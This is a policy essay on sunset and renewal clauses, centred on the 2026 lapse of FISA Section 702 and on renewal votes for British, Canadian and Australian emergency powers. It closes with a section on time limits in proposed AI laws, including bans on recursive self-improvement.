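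Members of Congress had more evidence in 2024. The FISA court had found that FBI agents often broke the search rules, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had recommended, by three votes to two, that a court approve searches for Americans' messages. In April the House split 212 to 212 on an amendment to require a warrant, which failed because a tie defeats an amendment. The Senate rejected a narrower version 50 to 42. Congress did write the FBI's internal approval procedures into the law, and it widened the range of companies that the government could order to help.

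Bargaining decided how long the 2024 renewal would last. A five-year bill stalled after 19 House Republicans voted against taking it up, and leaders then shortened the renewal to two years. That put the next deadline in 2026, when some holdouts hoped Donald Trump would be president and would rein in the programme. Trump was president by April 2026, but he wanted Congress to renew the programme unchanged.

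Congress had also needed extra time before both later renewals. It put a stopgap extension in a spending law in December 2017 and a four-month extension in the annual defence bill in December 2023. Still, the 2024 renewal was a fairly serious reconsideration, because members had new evidence and voted separately on the main alternative. Outright failure was unlikely, since the final bill won 65 percent of the votes cast in the House.

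### Two failed renewals and two stopgaps in April 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on Monday 20 April 2026. The Thursday night before, House Republican leaders tried to pass a deal to extend it to 2031 with some revisions. The deal and a procedural vote on a clean 18-month extension both failed, as the Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority* (2026) reported. According to PBS, some 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking the 18-month version, which Trump had demanded. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House agreed to a 10-day extension without a roll call. The Senate passed it by voice vote later that day, so voters could not see who in either chamber had supported it.

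On 29 April, late in the ten days, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. It increased the criminal penalties for abusing the programme and required FBI agents to provide written statements for searches involving Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill did not include the warrant requirement that reformers wanted.

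To win over Republican hardliners, House leaders also agreed to merge the renewal with an unrelated ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. The concession helped the renewal through the House but made it unacceptable in the Senate. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said the combined bill would be "very, very hard" for the Senate to pass and proposed a clean short extension instead.

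The Senate passed the short extension on 30 April, and the House accepted it by 261 votes to 111, hours before the deadline. News reports called it a 45-day extension, and Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 12 June.

The two stopgaps gave Congress almost eight more weeks. Members used the time to negotiate, but the public learned little new about the programme. On 30 April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Mark Warner, asked the administration to release the FISA court's latest order on Section 702 within 15 days. The order would have been useful evidence, because the court reviews how well agencies have followed the rules. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the order had been published by 22 June, and anoni.net reported in December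 that it was still secret.

The negotiations made progress. Cotton was proposing another three-year extension, apparently with Warner's support. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report, says the reforms under discussion were moderate and stopped short of a warrant requirement, and that a deal was far from certain.

### Ten days in June

On 2 June Trump chose Bill Pulte to become acting director of national intelligence later that month. Pulte, a housing finance regulator with no national security experience, had referred some of Trump's perceived enemies to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. Democrats who had supported Section 702 for years said they would let it lapse rather than renew it with Pulte in that post.

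Thune held a vote anyway, early on 5 June. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reports that the motion to take up a long-term renewal failed by 47 votes to 52. Seven Republicans voted against it, and John Fetterman was the only Democrat in favour. Warner's proposal to bar the head of another federal agency from also running national intelligence failed in the same session, on a 49 to 49 tie.

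Supporters warned against a lapse. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, as saying that losing the power would "significantly impair U.S. security". The government said that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on information collected under Section 702. That figure suggests the programme is valuable, but it doesn't show how much of the information agencies could have obtained in other ways.

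Reformers were equally firm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) that Congress should add a warrant requirement or let the law lapse.

On 11 June the House voted on another stopgap, to last until 2 July. Leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, but the bill lost 198 to 218, short of even a simple majority. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called it a "show vote" that Republicans knew they would lose. The House then left for a recess. The Senate tried to pass two short extensions by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but both failed, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash*, a trade association's account. The law expired at the end of the next day.

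### How much of the opposition was to the law itself

The party breakdown of the House votes helps to separate the dispute over warrants from the dispute over Pulte. Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) reports that on 29 April, 22 Republicans voted against the three-year bill and 42 Democrats voted for it. By the vote on the stopgap on 11 June, Republican opposition had barely changed, at 19 votes, but Democratic support had fallen to 7.

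But the two bills were different, and some Democrats who disliked a three-year renewal might normally have accepted a three-week one. The stopgap of 30 April is a closer match. It won 70 percent of the votes cast, but a similar bill won only 48 percent on 11 June. The main change between the two votes was the choice of Pulte.

If the seven Republican objectors in the Senate had voted with their party on 5 June, the renewal would still have had only 54 of the 60 votes that most bills need there. With those seven opposed, it needed 14 Democrats and got one. Pulte's selection therefore probably caused the law to lapse in June. But the dispute over warrants had prevented a long renewal in April and made Republican leaders dependent on Democratic votes.

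That dispute was about the law itself. *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (CBS News, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Lee: "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA". Representative Thomas Massie likewise asked leaders to include a warrant requirement if they wanted Republican votes (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). These members were reconsidering what the law should allow, and the expiry date gave them a way to insist on changes.

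Both sides of the debate over a warrant requirement can cite the FBI's searches for Americans' information. By the FBI's count, agents made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Officials called the latest change a slight increase, although it was 34 percent. Defenders can cite the drop since 2022 as a sign that internal rules work and a warrant requirement is less necessary. Reformers can reply that the requirement has become more practical, since a warrant for every search would have meant about 330 applications a day in 2022 but only about 20 a day in 2025.

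It is harder to say whether the Democrats' objection to Pulte was also about the law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that Pulte could in theory search for information about Americans, and compared this to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". When officials approve their own searches, the safety of the power depends on who they are, and a warrant requirement would reduce that dependence. But the Democrats who seemed ready on 1 June to accept a deal without a warrant requirement had learned nothing new about Section 702 by 5 June. Jeffries told Republicans that Democrats would return to negotiations if Trump reversed his choice of Pulte.

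The bargain partly worked. Within hours of the House vote, Trump said he would nominate the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton as permanent director, although Pulte would still serve "for a short while". If Section 702 had been permanent, Democrats could not have used it to pressure Trump over an appointment.

On 14 June, two days after Section 702 lapsed, Trump said he would oppose any renewal without the SAVE America Act, an elections bill that would require voters to show more identification, as Axios' *Trump ties FISA renewal to his stalled voting bill* (2026) reports. Until then he had repeatedly urged Congress to renew the power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Ties Spy Powers Extension to Controversial Voter ID Bill*. On 15 June Thune called the combination unrealistic, Deseret News (2026) reported. Trump's demand came too late to cause the lapse, but it made it harder to restore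 the law quickly, because the elections bill lacked the votes to pass the Senate.

Congress had still not restored Section 702 by early December, even though Pulte had been removed and the Senate had later confirmed Clayton. *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying* (Silverio, 2026) reports that the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and two colleagues said in July that they would not support renewal under Clayton. Warner and Mark Kelly of Arizona supported renewal without a warrant requirement. Pulte's appointment had united Democrats who disagreed about the law, and they divided again once it was no longer the main issue.

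### The transition clause

Surveillance continued after the lapse because a transition clause keeps any order or directive issued under Section 702 in effect until its own expiry date. The FISA court had approved a new certification in March 2026, before the law's original expiry date, and certifications last up to a year. According to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, agencies can therefore continue to collect communications until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse.

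The clause protects the programme from a lapse for longest if the court approves the yearly certification just before the expiry date. If the court had last approved the programme in July 2025, the clause would have kept it going for only about a month after 12 June.

The Congressional Research Service writes that after the certification expires, the government will generally need an individual order for each target under the older parts of FISA. To cover as many targets as it had in 2025, it would have to obtain about 960 orders a day. It would also need probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent, so it would presumably have to drop most of them or use other methods. Losing the certification in March 2027 would be far more disruptive to the intelligence agencies than the lapse in June 2026.

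The Section 702 clause lets the whole programme continue for a limited time after the law lapses, whereas the clause that followed the USA PATRIOT Act's expiry has no end date but covers only older investigations and offences. The Section 702 clause gives Congress a chance to finish negotiating without an abrupt loss of intelligence, which is useful when a law lapses because of a dispute over something else.

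However, the clause weakens the pressure to decide. Members who refused to renew Section 702 on 11 June could reasonably expect collection to continue the next morning. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, guessed that the programme would "probably continue", though Himes was less sure. A threat to let the law lapse was therefore less serious than the official warnings implied, and both sides could hold out longer.

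The clause also limits what anyone can learn from the lapse. The agencies were still using Section 702, so a summer without incident would not show that the country can do without it. That weakens the suggestion in Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) that events would test the warnings national security hawks had made for years.

The executive might also try to replace the expired law. On 6 June Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify the targets they might lose and other ways of watching them. They also asked for a draft executive order, if necessary, to authorize surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would weaken the legislature's threat to let a law lapse, as the Texas governor's rescue of the plumbing board did.

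### Whether companies would comply

Some supporters of renewal worried that a transition clause would not be enough, because the government depends on private companies to hand over the data. Himes said nobody had tested in court whether a certification could support the programme after the law lapsed. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, feared that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits and hesitate to cooperate.

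The clause addresses much of Crawford's concern. According to the Congressional Research Service, the liability protections "shall continue to apply to any directive" under the clause. Congress amended the transition procedures in the same law that set the June expiry date.

There was also a precedent in the Protect America Act, a forerunner of Section 702 that Congress passed in 2007 with a term of only six months. Congress extended it by 15 days and then let it expire in February 2008. Yahoo had refused to comply with directives issued under the Act, and the government had asked the FISA court to compel it. The court ruled that it could still enforce the directives after the Act lapsed, because the Act's transition clause kept them in effect until their own expiry dates.

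The precedent is strong but not conclusive. A higher court upheld the decision against Yahoo without addressing whether the lapse had removed the FISA court's power to hear the case. The two clauses are also worded slightly differently, although the newer one is at least as clear about directives. Himes was right that no court had tested this clause, but a very similar one had survived a court challenge.

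Companies could still delay complying. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told NPR that the FISA court has 30 days to resolve such a challenge, and that a company that did not comply risked a fine of $250,000 a day. Thirty days of fines would total $7.5 million, which the largest technology companies could easily afford if they wanted to make a point to their customers. The court took about five months to resolve the Yahoo case, but that was under the earlier law. People close to the intelligence agencies warned that even a short pause would be risky before the World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary.

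Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could eliminate by passing an extension. Goitein considered the risk limited and wanted Congress to use the opportunity for reform. They disagreed more about whether reform was worth a small chance of losing some intelligence than about what was likely to happen. In December, anoni.net reported that collection had not stopped.

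### The attempt to renew through the defence bill

In November 2026 Democrats won control of both chambers for the Congress that begins in January. Supporters of Section 702 then tried to restore it before the old Congress ended. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told Politico that the plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The defence bill is a typical must-pass bill.

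Himes also wanted to act before his own party took over. He said that if Congress waited until early 2027, "it's going to be a very different 702 that gets reauthorized". He raised the matter with Thune, Silverio reports, and told Politico that he would prefer to finish in 2026 but expected Congress to act in the first quarter of 2027 if that failed. This timetable fits the certification's expiry in March, not the June date in the statute, which had already passed.

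In a joint letter that anoni.net describes, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA warned Congress that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. Because collection was continuing, the main danger in November was that a company might refuse to comply or that Congress would miss the March deadline as well. The new Congress will have about ten weeks before that deadline to write and pass a bill, which Congress failed to do in the first half of 2026. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but not for putting the renewal in the defence bill.

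Opponents objected to both the timing and the method. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that on 12 November more than 25 civil society groups urged Congress to keep Section 702 out of must-pass bills. The groups wrote that adding it during the final negotiations between the chambers, without adequate debate and a vote, would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". They wanted a warrant requirement and a ban on the government avoiding such rules by buying Americans' data from commercial brokers.

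The groups have a strong point about accountability. Once negotiators for the two chambers agree on a final defence bill, members normally have to accept or reject the whole text. A member who wanted to fund the armed forces but also require warrants could not vote for both, and the roll call would not record that preference. Some of those voting would also be leaving Congress within weeks. This would let many members avoid the public vote that Hamilton wanted.

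Supporters can answer that the old Congress has debated Section 702 at length and that members' positions are well known. The House has also held recorded votes on it. But Himes's prediction implies that the choice of date and bill would determine the law's content, even though the evidence about the programme would be the same in December as in February. Reformers were also considering timing, and were waiting for the new Congress because they expected to have more votes there.

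On 18 November negotiators were still working on the defence bill and had not decided whether to include Section 702. On 4 December anoni.net reported no later decision. Section 702 therefore remained repealed, and the agencies continued to collect communications under the certification that runs until March.

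## Renewal votes in the British, Canadian and Australian parliaments

Congress has to pass a bill to renew Section 702, and leaders can merge that bill with a digital currency ban or put it in the defence bill. British ministers usually renew a temporary power through an order or motion on that subject alone, which members of parliament (MPs) can only accept or reject. Canada held a vote of this kind in 2007, while Australia renews its powers by passing bills. A separate yes-or-no vote keeps out unrelated deals and puts each member's position on record, as Hamilton wanted, but it doesn't let members vote to keep only part of the law.

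These parliaments also differ from Congress in who controls the result. A British, Canadian or Australian government needs the support of the lower house to stay in office, and usually has a majority there. This is close to the single-gate case described in the first section, where the default makes no difference.

### Britain's terrorism powers since 1974

The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 about a week after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. At first it needed renewal every six months, and later versions needed it every year. MPs could approve or reject each renewal order but could not amend it. Labour, whose government had introduced the law, voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, but Conservative governments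 had the votes to win. The "temporary provisions" continued in successive Acts until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them.

MPs had independent evidence for some of these votes. Lord Jellicoe's 1983 review led to a new Act with a five-year limit as well as the yearly votes. In 1987 Viscount Colville recommended that the government give up the power to exclude people, but the government kept it for another decade. Substantial changes came when ministers chose to write a new Act, because a renewal order could only continue the old one.

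After September 2001, the British Parliament allowed the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects whom the government could not deport. Only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing this power, including the minister proposing the renewal, according to Molloy and colleagues. The renewal votes left the power in place, but after the country's highest court ruled in December 2004 that it breached human rights, Parliament replaced it with control orders, which placed restrictions such as curfews on suspects whom no court had convicted.

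Parliament had to renew control orders every year, and an independent reviewer, Lord Carlile, reported on them annually. Only 13 of the 646 MPs attended the first renewal debate, in 2006. JUSTICE, a law reform group, complained that the debates on indefinite detention and control orders were typically "rushed affairs". In 2011 Parliament replaced control orders with a milder version that also had an independent reviewer and would expire after five years unless renewed. The responsible House of Commons committee debated its renewal for 32 minutes.

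One British expiry date did lead to a change. In 2006 Parliament raised the limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 28, but the longer limit would lapse without a yearly order. In January 2011 a new coalition government did not ask for another order, and the limit fell back to 14 days. The expiry date made this easy because ministers did not have to act. But the coalition had a majority and could have repealed a permanent 28-day limit, so the change of government probably mattered more than the expiry date.

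### The six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in about four days, with a two-year expiry date for most of its provisions. Some MPs thought two years was too long, and the government agreed to ask the Commons every six months whether the temporary provisions should continue (Fowler 2021, *Coronavirus Act renewal*). If MPs voted against this, ministers had 21 days to end all of those provisions except the ones that fell under the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

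British MPs voted to continue the temporary provisions of the Coronavirus Act 2020 by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. The Herald reported that more than 300 MPs did not take part in the first vote. Parliamentary rules capped the September debate at 90 minutes, and Hansard's *Coronavirus Act 2020 (Review of Temporary Provisions) Debate* (2020) records the Speaker telling backbenchers that they would have three minutes each. If party spokespeople used half the time, 15 backbenchers could speak. Charles Walker, a senior Conservative, called the limit an "utter, utter disgrace". De Londras (2021), in *Six-Monthly Votes on the Coronavirus Act 2020*, quotes the MP Ian Blackford warning that the reviews must not become "a rubber-stamping exercise". The March debate lasted three and a half hours but also covered three other pandemic items.

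MPs could in principle amend the motion, but the Speaker selected no amendments at either vote. In 2020 he reasoned that an amendment might make it unclear what the House had decided, which the courts would then have to settle. Graham Brady, a Conservative backbencher, had wanted an amendment requiring ministers to seek approval before imposing national restrictions. That attempt failed, but the health secretary promised during the debate that the Commons would vote on such restrictions in advance wherever possible. Brady's supporters used the renewal to win a concession about other laws, much as the bargaining view predicts.

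The votes may also have helped to remove unneeded powers. Ministers had to publish a report on the Act every two months, and Fowler thinks this made it harder for them to keep unused provisions. Before the vote of March 2021, the government named 12 provisions it was willing to end, partly to reassure MPs about the rest. But it did not act until it had won the vote, and the changes took effect only in July. The Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that the reports gave minimal detail and did not cover the Act's effects on equality and human rights.

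The Act was also much less important than the argument about it suggested. By October 2021 ministers had issued 513 sets of pandemic regulations, and only 26 (5 percent) relied on the Coronavirus Act. The rules on lockdowns, face coverings and hotel quarantine came from a public health Act of 1984, so MPs could not have ended a lockdown by voting against renewal. Fowler still considers the votes better than nothing, because ministers can use broad powers in most other Acts for decades without asking MPs again.

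### Canada's refusal of 2007

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 contained two powers that would expire after about five years unless both houses of Parliament extended them. One let police arrest terrorism suspects without a warrant and hold them for up to three days without charge. The other, called an investigative hearing, let a judge compel people to testify about terrorism. On 27 February 2007, two days before the powers were due to expire, the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them, as Liu (2007) reports in *House of Commons Votes Not to Extend Anti-Terror Provisions*.

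This vote was as rigid as the British ones, because the Act fixed the wording of the motion and barred amendments. But members had far more time to debate it. The House discussed the extension on 9, 12 and 26 February and voted the next day, according to records on openparliament.ca.

The Act also required committees of both houses to review the whole law after three years. Roach (2007), in *Better Late Than Never*, points out that the reviews ran late, so members debated the extension without the full results. Members had a Commons committee's interim report on the two powers, and the Senate's committee reported days before the vote. Both committees favoured extending the powers with some changes or further review. The Liberals cited the committees' criticisms and told the House of Commons that the provisions should end "because they are flawed". Since nobody could amend the motion, members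 who wanted revised powers had to choose between the existing powers and none.

Party politics explains much of the result. A Liberal government had introduced the powers, but by 2007 the Liberals were in opposition to a Conservative minority government with about 125 of the 308 seats. The Conservatives wanted to extend the powers for three years. All but two of the Liberals present voted against the extension, along with every member of the two smaller opposition parties, according to CBC News' *MPs vote against extending anti-terrorism measures* (2007). The extension would have passed the Commons if 18 of those opponents had voted for it.

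The powers were also easy to give up. CBS News' *Canada Scraps 2 Anti-Terrorism Measures* noted that the authorities had never used either one. *Parliament scraps anti-terror measures* (Ljunggren, 2007) gives this lack of use as the reason for the refusal, whereas the Liberals' speech stressed the flaws. The government argued that punishing terrorists after an attack was not enough when terrorism could kill on a massive scale, and accused its opponents of being soft on terror. That accusation would probably have done more damage if police had been using the powers to hold suspects.

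Canada's vote meets most of the test in the first section. Members had committee reports and five years of experience with the powers, they debated for days, and renewal failed on a recorded vote. Yet nearly all of them voted with their party, as in the Sedition Act vote of 1801, so the evidence may have changed few minds. The expiry date still mattered, because if the powers had been permanent, the opposition would have had to get a repeal bill through both houses against the government's wishes.

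The Conservatives soon tried to restore the powers. A Library of Parliament summary describes a bill, S-3, that would have brought them back for five years and required two ministers to state every year whether Parliament should extend them. The bill did not become law. In 2013, six years after refusing to renew them, Parliament restored both powers, again with a five-year limit. The Conservatives had by then won a majority, and the Liberals, still in opposition, voted for the powers this time.

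### Australia's repeated extensions

Australia renews its counter-terrorism powers by passing bills, so members can change the powers as well as the expiry date. In 2005 Parliament introduced control orders, preventative detention orders and wider police stop-and-search powers, all with expiry dates. Ferris (2023) counted that year's extension, to 7 December 2026, as the fifth in *Counter-Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2023*. Parliament's intelligence and security committee supported the extension, and the bill also changed some conditions for using the powers, according to Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence and Security Committee supports AFP counter-terrorism powers Bill* (2023). An earlier extension, in 2021, passed before the committee had finished its review, according to a statement published by Liberal Party NSW.

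The government introduced the next extension on 12 August 2026, less than four months before the deadline. The bill would continue the powers to December 2029 and let control orders for people aged 14 to 17 last up to 12 months instead of three. The opposition's Julian Leeser complained of "false urgency", since the government had chosen the expiry date itself in 2023. But he also told the House that the powers "must not lapse" and that the opposition would not oppose the bill in that chamber (Leeser 2026, *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*). An opposition gives up most of the leverage an expiry date could offer when it rules out a lapse.

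The committee had until 6 October to report. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of “Fascist-Ready” Counterterrorism Laws* (2026) reported on 20 November that another counter-terrorism bill had passed. The bill was probably this one, and if so, this was the sixth extension in 21 years.

Australia also has an Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who reviews such laws and reports to the government and Parliament. The monitor's influence has varied. In 2012 the first monitor, Bret Walker, recommended repealing preventative detention orders and control orders in their existing form. Parliament extended both in 2014, when the Islamic State group was attracting Australian recruits. A later monitor, Roger Gyles, recommended in 2016 that the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, lose its power to detain people for questioning, which it had never used.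 Parliament removed that power in 2020.

More recently, a monitor reviewed the orders that courts can impose on terrorist offenders who have finished their sentences. Parliament received the report in March 2023, but the government did not formally respond until the day it introduced the 2026 bill. *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws* (Rowland and Burke, 2026) says the government carefully considered the monitor's recommendations when it wrote the bill, which makes control orders the main way to supervise such offenders after release. The deadline may have prompted the government to respond. But Parliament had already renewed other counter-terrorism powers once in the meantime, and the report, by then more than three years old, was less useful than a fresh one.

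ASIO's power to compel people to answer questions shows what can happen when members can amend a renewal. Parliament first granted the power in 2003 and had extended it five times by July 2025. The government then proposed to make it permanent and widen its scope. Parliament gained time by extending the power by 18 months, to March 2027, as Hawke (2026) recounts in *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025*. The intelligence committee supported making the power permanent with stronger safeguards, according to Parliament of Australia's *Tackling terrorism*.

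In June 2026, the government dropped its plan to make the powers permanent. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026) credits public opposition and resistance in Parliament. The final law, passed on 20 August, kept a three-year expiry date but let ASIO question adults about more subjects, including sabotage and serious threats to the border. It still allows ASIO to question children as young as 14, although the agency had suggested in 2024 that Parliament end the questioning of minors. The law firm campaigns against these powers, but the dates and provisions it lists are specific.

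Anthony Albanese called the questioning powers "draconian" when they were first before Parliament and Labor was in opposition. As prime minister, he led the government that proposed making them permanent. The Canadian Liberals introduced their powers in government and voted them down in opposition. In both countries, a party's view of the powers seems to have depended partly on whether it was in office.

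### Whether a better review would help

Molloy and colleagues want the clause itself to specify who will review a law, when, and what questions they must answer. They cite a climate law in the Australian state of Tasmania, which requires reviewers to assess how far it is achieving its aims and whether further legislation is needed. They also want plain dates. Canada's two powers expired on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006, a date few citizens could have worked out.

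One of their model clauses is in the British law of 2011 that replaced control orders, because that law required an independent reviewer to report every year. This is the law that the Commons committee debated for 32 minutes. The reviewer's reports may still have improved the law at other times, but an independent report does not guarantee a serious debate. Australia's experience suggests that a clause should also require the government to respond to the report well before the vote.

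Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005) were more pessimistic in an earlier study for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*. They looked at nine countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, and at the European Union, and found that expiry and review clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. The specialist ministries and interest groups that helped create a rule already have the expertise and allies to defend it, so an expiry date mainly prompts them to mobilise. People who want less regulation rarely have equally strong allies. The defenders McKinley described are therefore well prepared to win a renewal vote.

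Wegrich and colleagues think the criteria for a review affect which side it helps. Most reviews assess whether a rule is achieving its purpose, such as safety at work, and so favour the specialists who believe in that purpose. A review that also had to measure the costs would help the rule's critics. The same reasoning applies to terrorism powers. A review that considers only whether the police find a power useful will usually conclude that they do. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was in effect asking for the costs of the Coronavirus Act to be counted too.

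The Bertelsmann study judged the clauses by whether they reduced regulation, so a careful review that ended in renewal would not count as a success. It relied largely on earlier literature and noted a substantial lack of evidence about how such clauses work.

### Comparing the votes

The table gives each government's majority in the lower house after the most recent election.

| Renewal | Power to amend | Independent report | Time for debate | Majority | Result |
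|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, control orders, 2006 | No | Yes | Short, 13 MPs present | 66 | Renewed |
| Britain, successor to control orders, 2016 | No | Yes | 32 minutes in committee | 12 | Renewed |
| Britain, Coronavirus Act, September 2020 | None in practice | No, ministers' reports | About 90 minutes | 80 | Renewed |
| Canada, arrests and hearings, 2007 | No | No, committee reports | Parts of three days | None | Expired |
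| Australia, ASIO questioning, 2026 | Yes | Committee report | 13 months from bill to law | 38 | Renewed and widened |
| Australia, control orders and related powers, 2026 | Yes | Yes, on some powers | About three months | 38 | Apparently renewed |

Canada's government was the only one without a majority, and the only one to lose. That fits the idea that a government with a secure majority will get its renewal whatever the form of the vote. But a government without a majority does not always lose. Britain's Labour government had no majority in the late 1970s and still renewed the Prevention of Terrorism Act, because the Conservatives did not try to end it. Australia's government has no majority in the Senate, but the main opposition party supports most of these powers. A renewal is at risk only if the government needs votes from a party willing to let the power lapse.

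Allowing amendments seems to affect the content of a renewal more than its chances of passing. In Australia, members changed the ASIO bill over 13 months, and the agency ended up with wider powers than before. A yes-or-no motion would have prevented both that expansion and new safeguards. The Canadian vote suggests that a ban on amendments can make refusal more likely, since members who wanted changes had no better way to get them than voting against renewal.

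Longer debates do not necessarily produce better decisions either. A government that expects a close vote has to allow more time for argument, so the same division of opinion may explain both a long debate and a defeat. Ninety minutes is too short for 650 MPs to examine a complicated Act. But in September 2020 the government had a majority of 80 and most of the opposition was unwilling to end the Act, so another day of debate would probably not have changed the result.

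Six votes cannot separate the effects of four features. Even with only two possible values per feature, there would be 16 combinations, and most are missing from the table. Only one renewal failed, so anything peculiar to Canada in 2007 could be the reason, including that the police had never used the powers. The votes are also the ones that attracted comment, so they are not a reliable guide to how often parliaments refuse renewals. The cases can only rule out some general claims. The Canadian vote shows that a yes-or-no motion is not always a formality, and the 32-minute debate shows that an independent report is not always enough to make members look closely.

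## What the record implies for time limits on automated AI research

Legislatures have been renewing terrorism powers for fifty years, but few AI laws carry an expiry date. No bill seems to permit automated AI research, in which AI agents do AI research and development with little or no human direction, for a fixed term. Most proposals would restrict recursive self-improvement, a narrower idea in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These restrictions would usually last until a regulator or legislature acts, with no set end date.

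### AI laws and bills with an expiry date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act has an expiry date, and the legislature has already renewed it once. The Act, which took effect on 1 May 2024, requires businesses in licensed professions, such as accounting and nursing, to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. It was first due to expire on 7 May 2025, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* explains. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved that date and changed nothing else. Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists the new date as 1 July 2027.

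This clean renewal took only 11 days from introduction to final text, according to *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), a page on the bill tracker LegiPlex. But in the same session, a second bill from the Utah Legislature narrowed the disclosure duty and also extended the date, so legislators did reconsider the law's content. They had little experience with the law, because the renewal bill appeared less than ten months after the Act took effect.

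The Utah Act also lets a state office grant AI developers temporary "regulatory mitigations", according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025). Such arrangements, often called sandboxes, relax some rules while a company tries out a product. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in 2025, would create a federal version with two-year waivers, renewable for up to ten years in total. Sandbox permissions expire, but they mainly cover products that reach customers, and a laboratory's internal experiments raise different risks.

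Congress has also considered temporary bans on state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop one from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems, but still let them regulate how people use those systems, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News*. If the draft became law, it would probably block any state limit on automated AI research during that time. If Congress then deadlocked over whether to extend the ban, states would regain the power to set such limits.

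### Pauses that end on a condition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, when some people in industry and government were already calling for a pause in the most advanced AI development (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

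The pause has no end date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says it would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. In November, Reason reported that Casar had called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That Congress does not meet until January 2027, so the length of any such ban is still undecided.

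Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act has a similar structure. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Under both bills, the regulator's decision would end the restriction, and Congress would not have to vote again.

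The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new AI data centres "until legislation is passed and such legislation expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The Act would be a permanent law by Gersen's definition.

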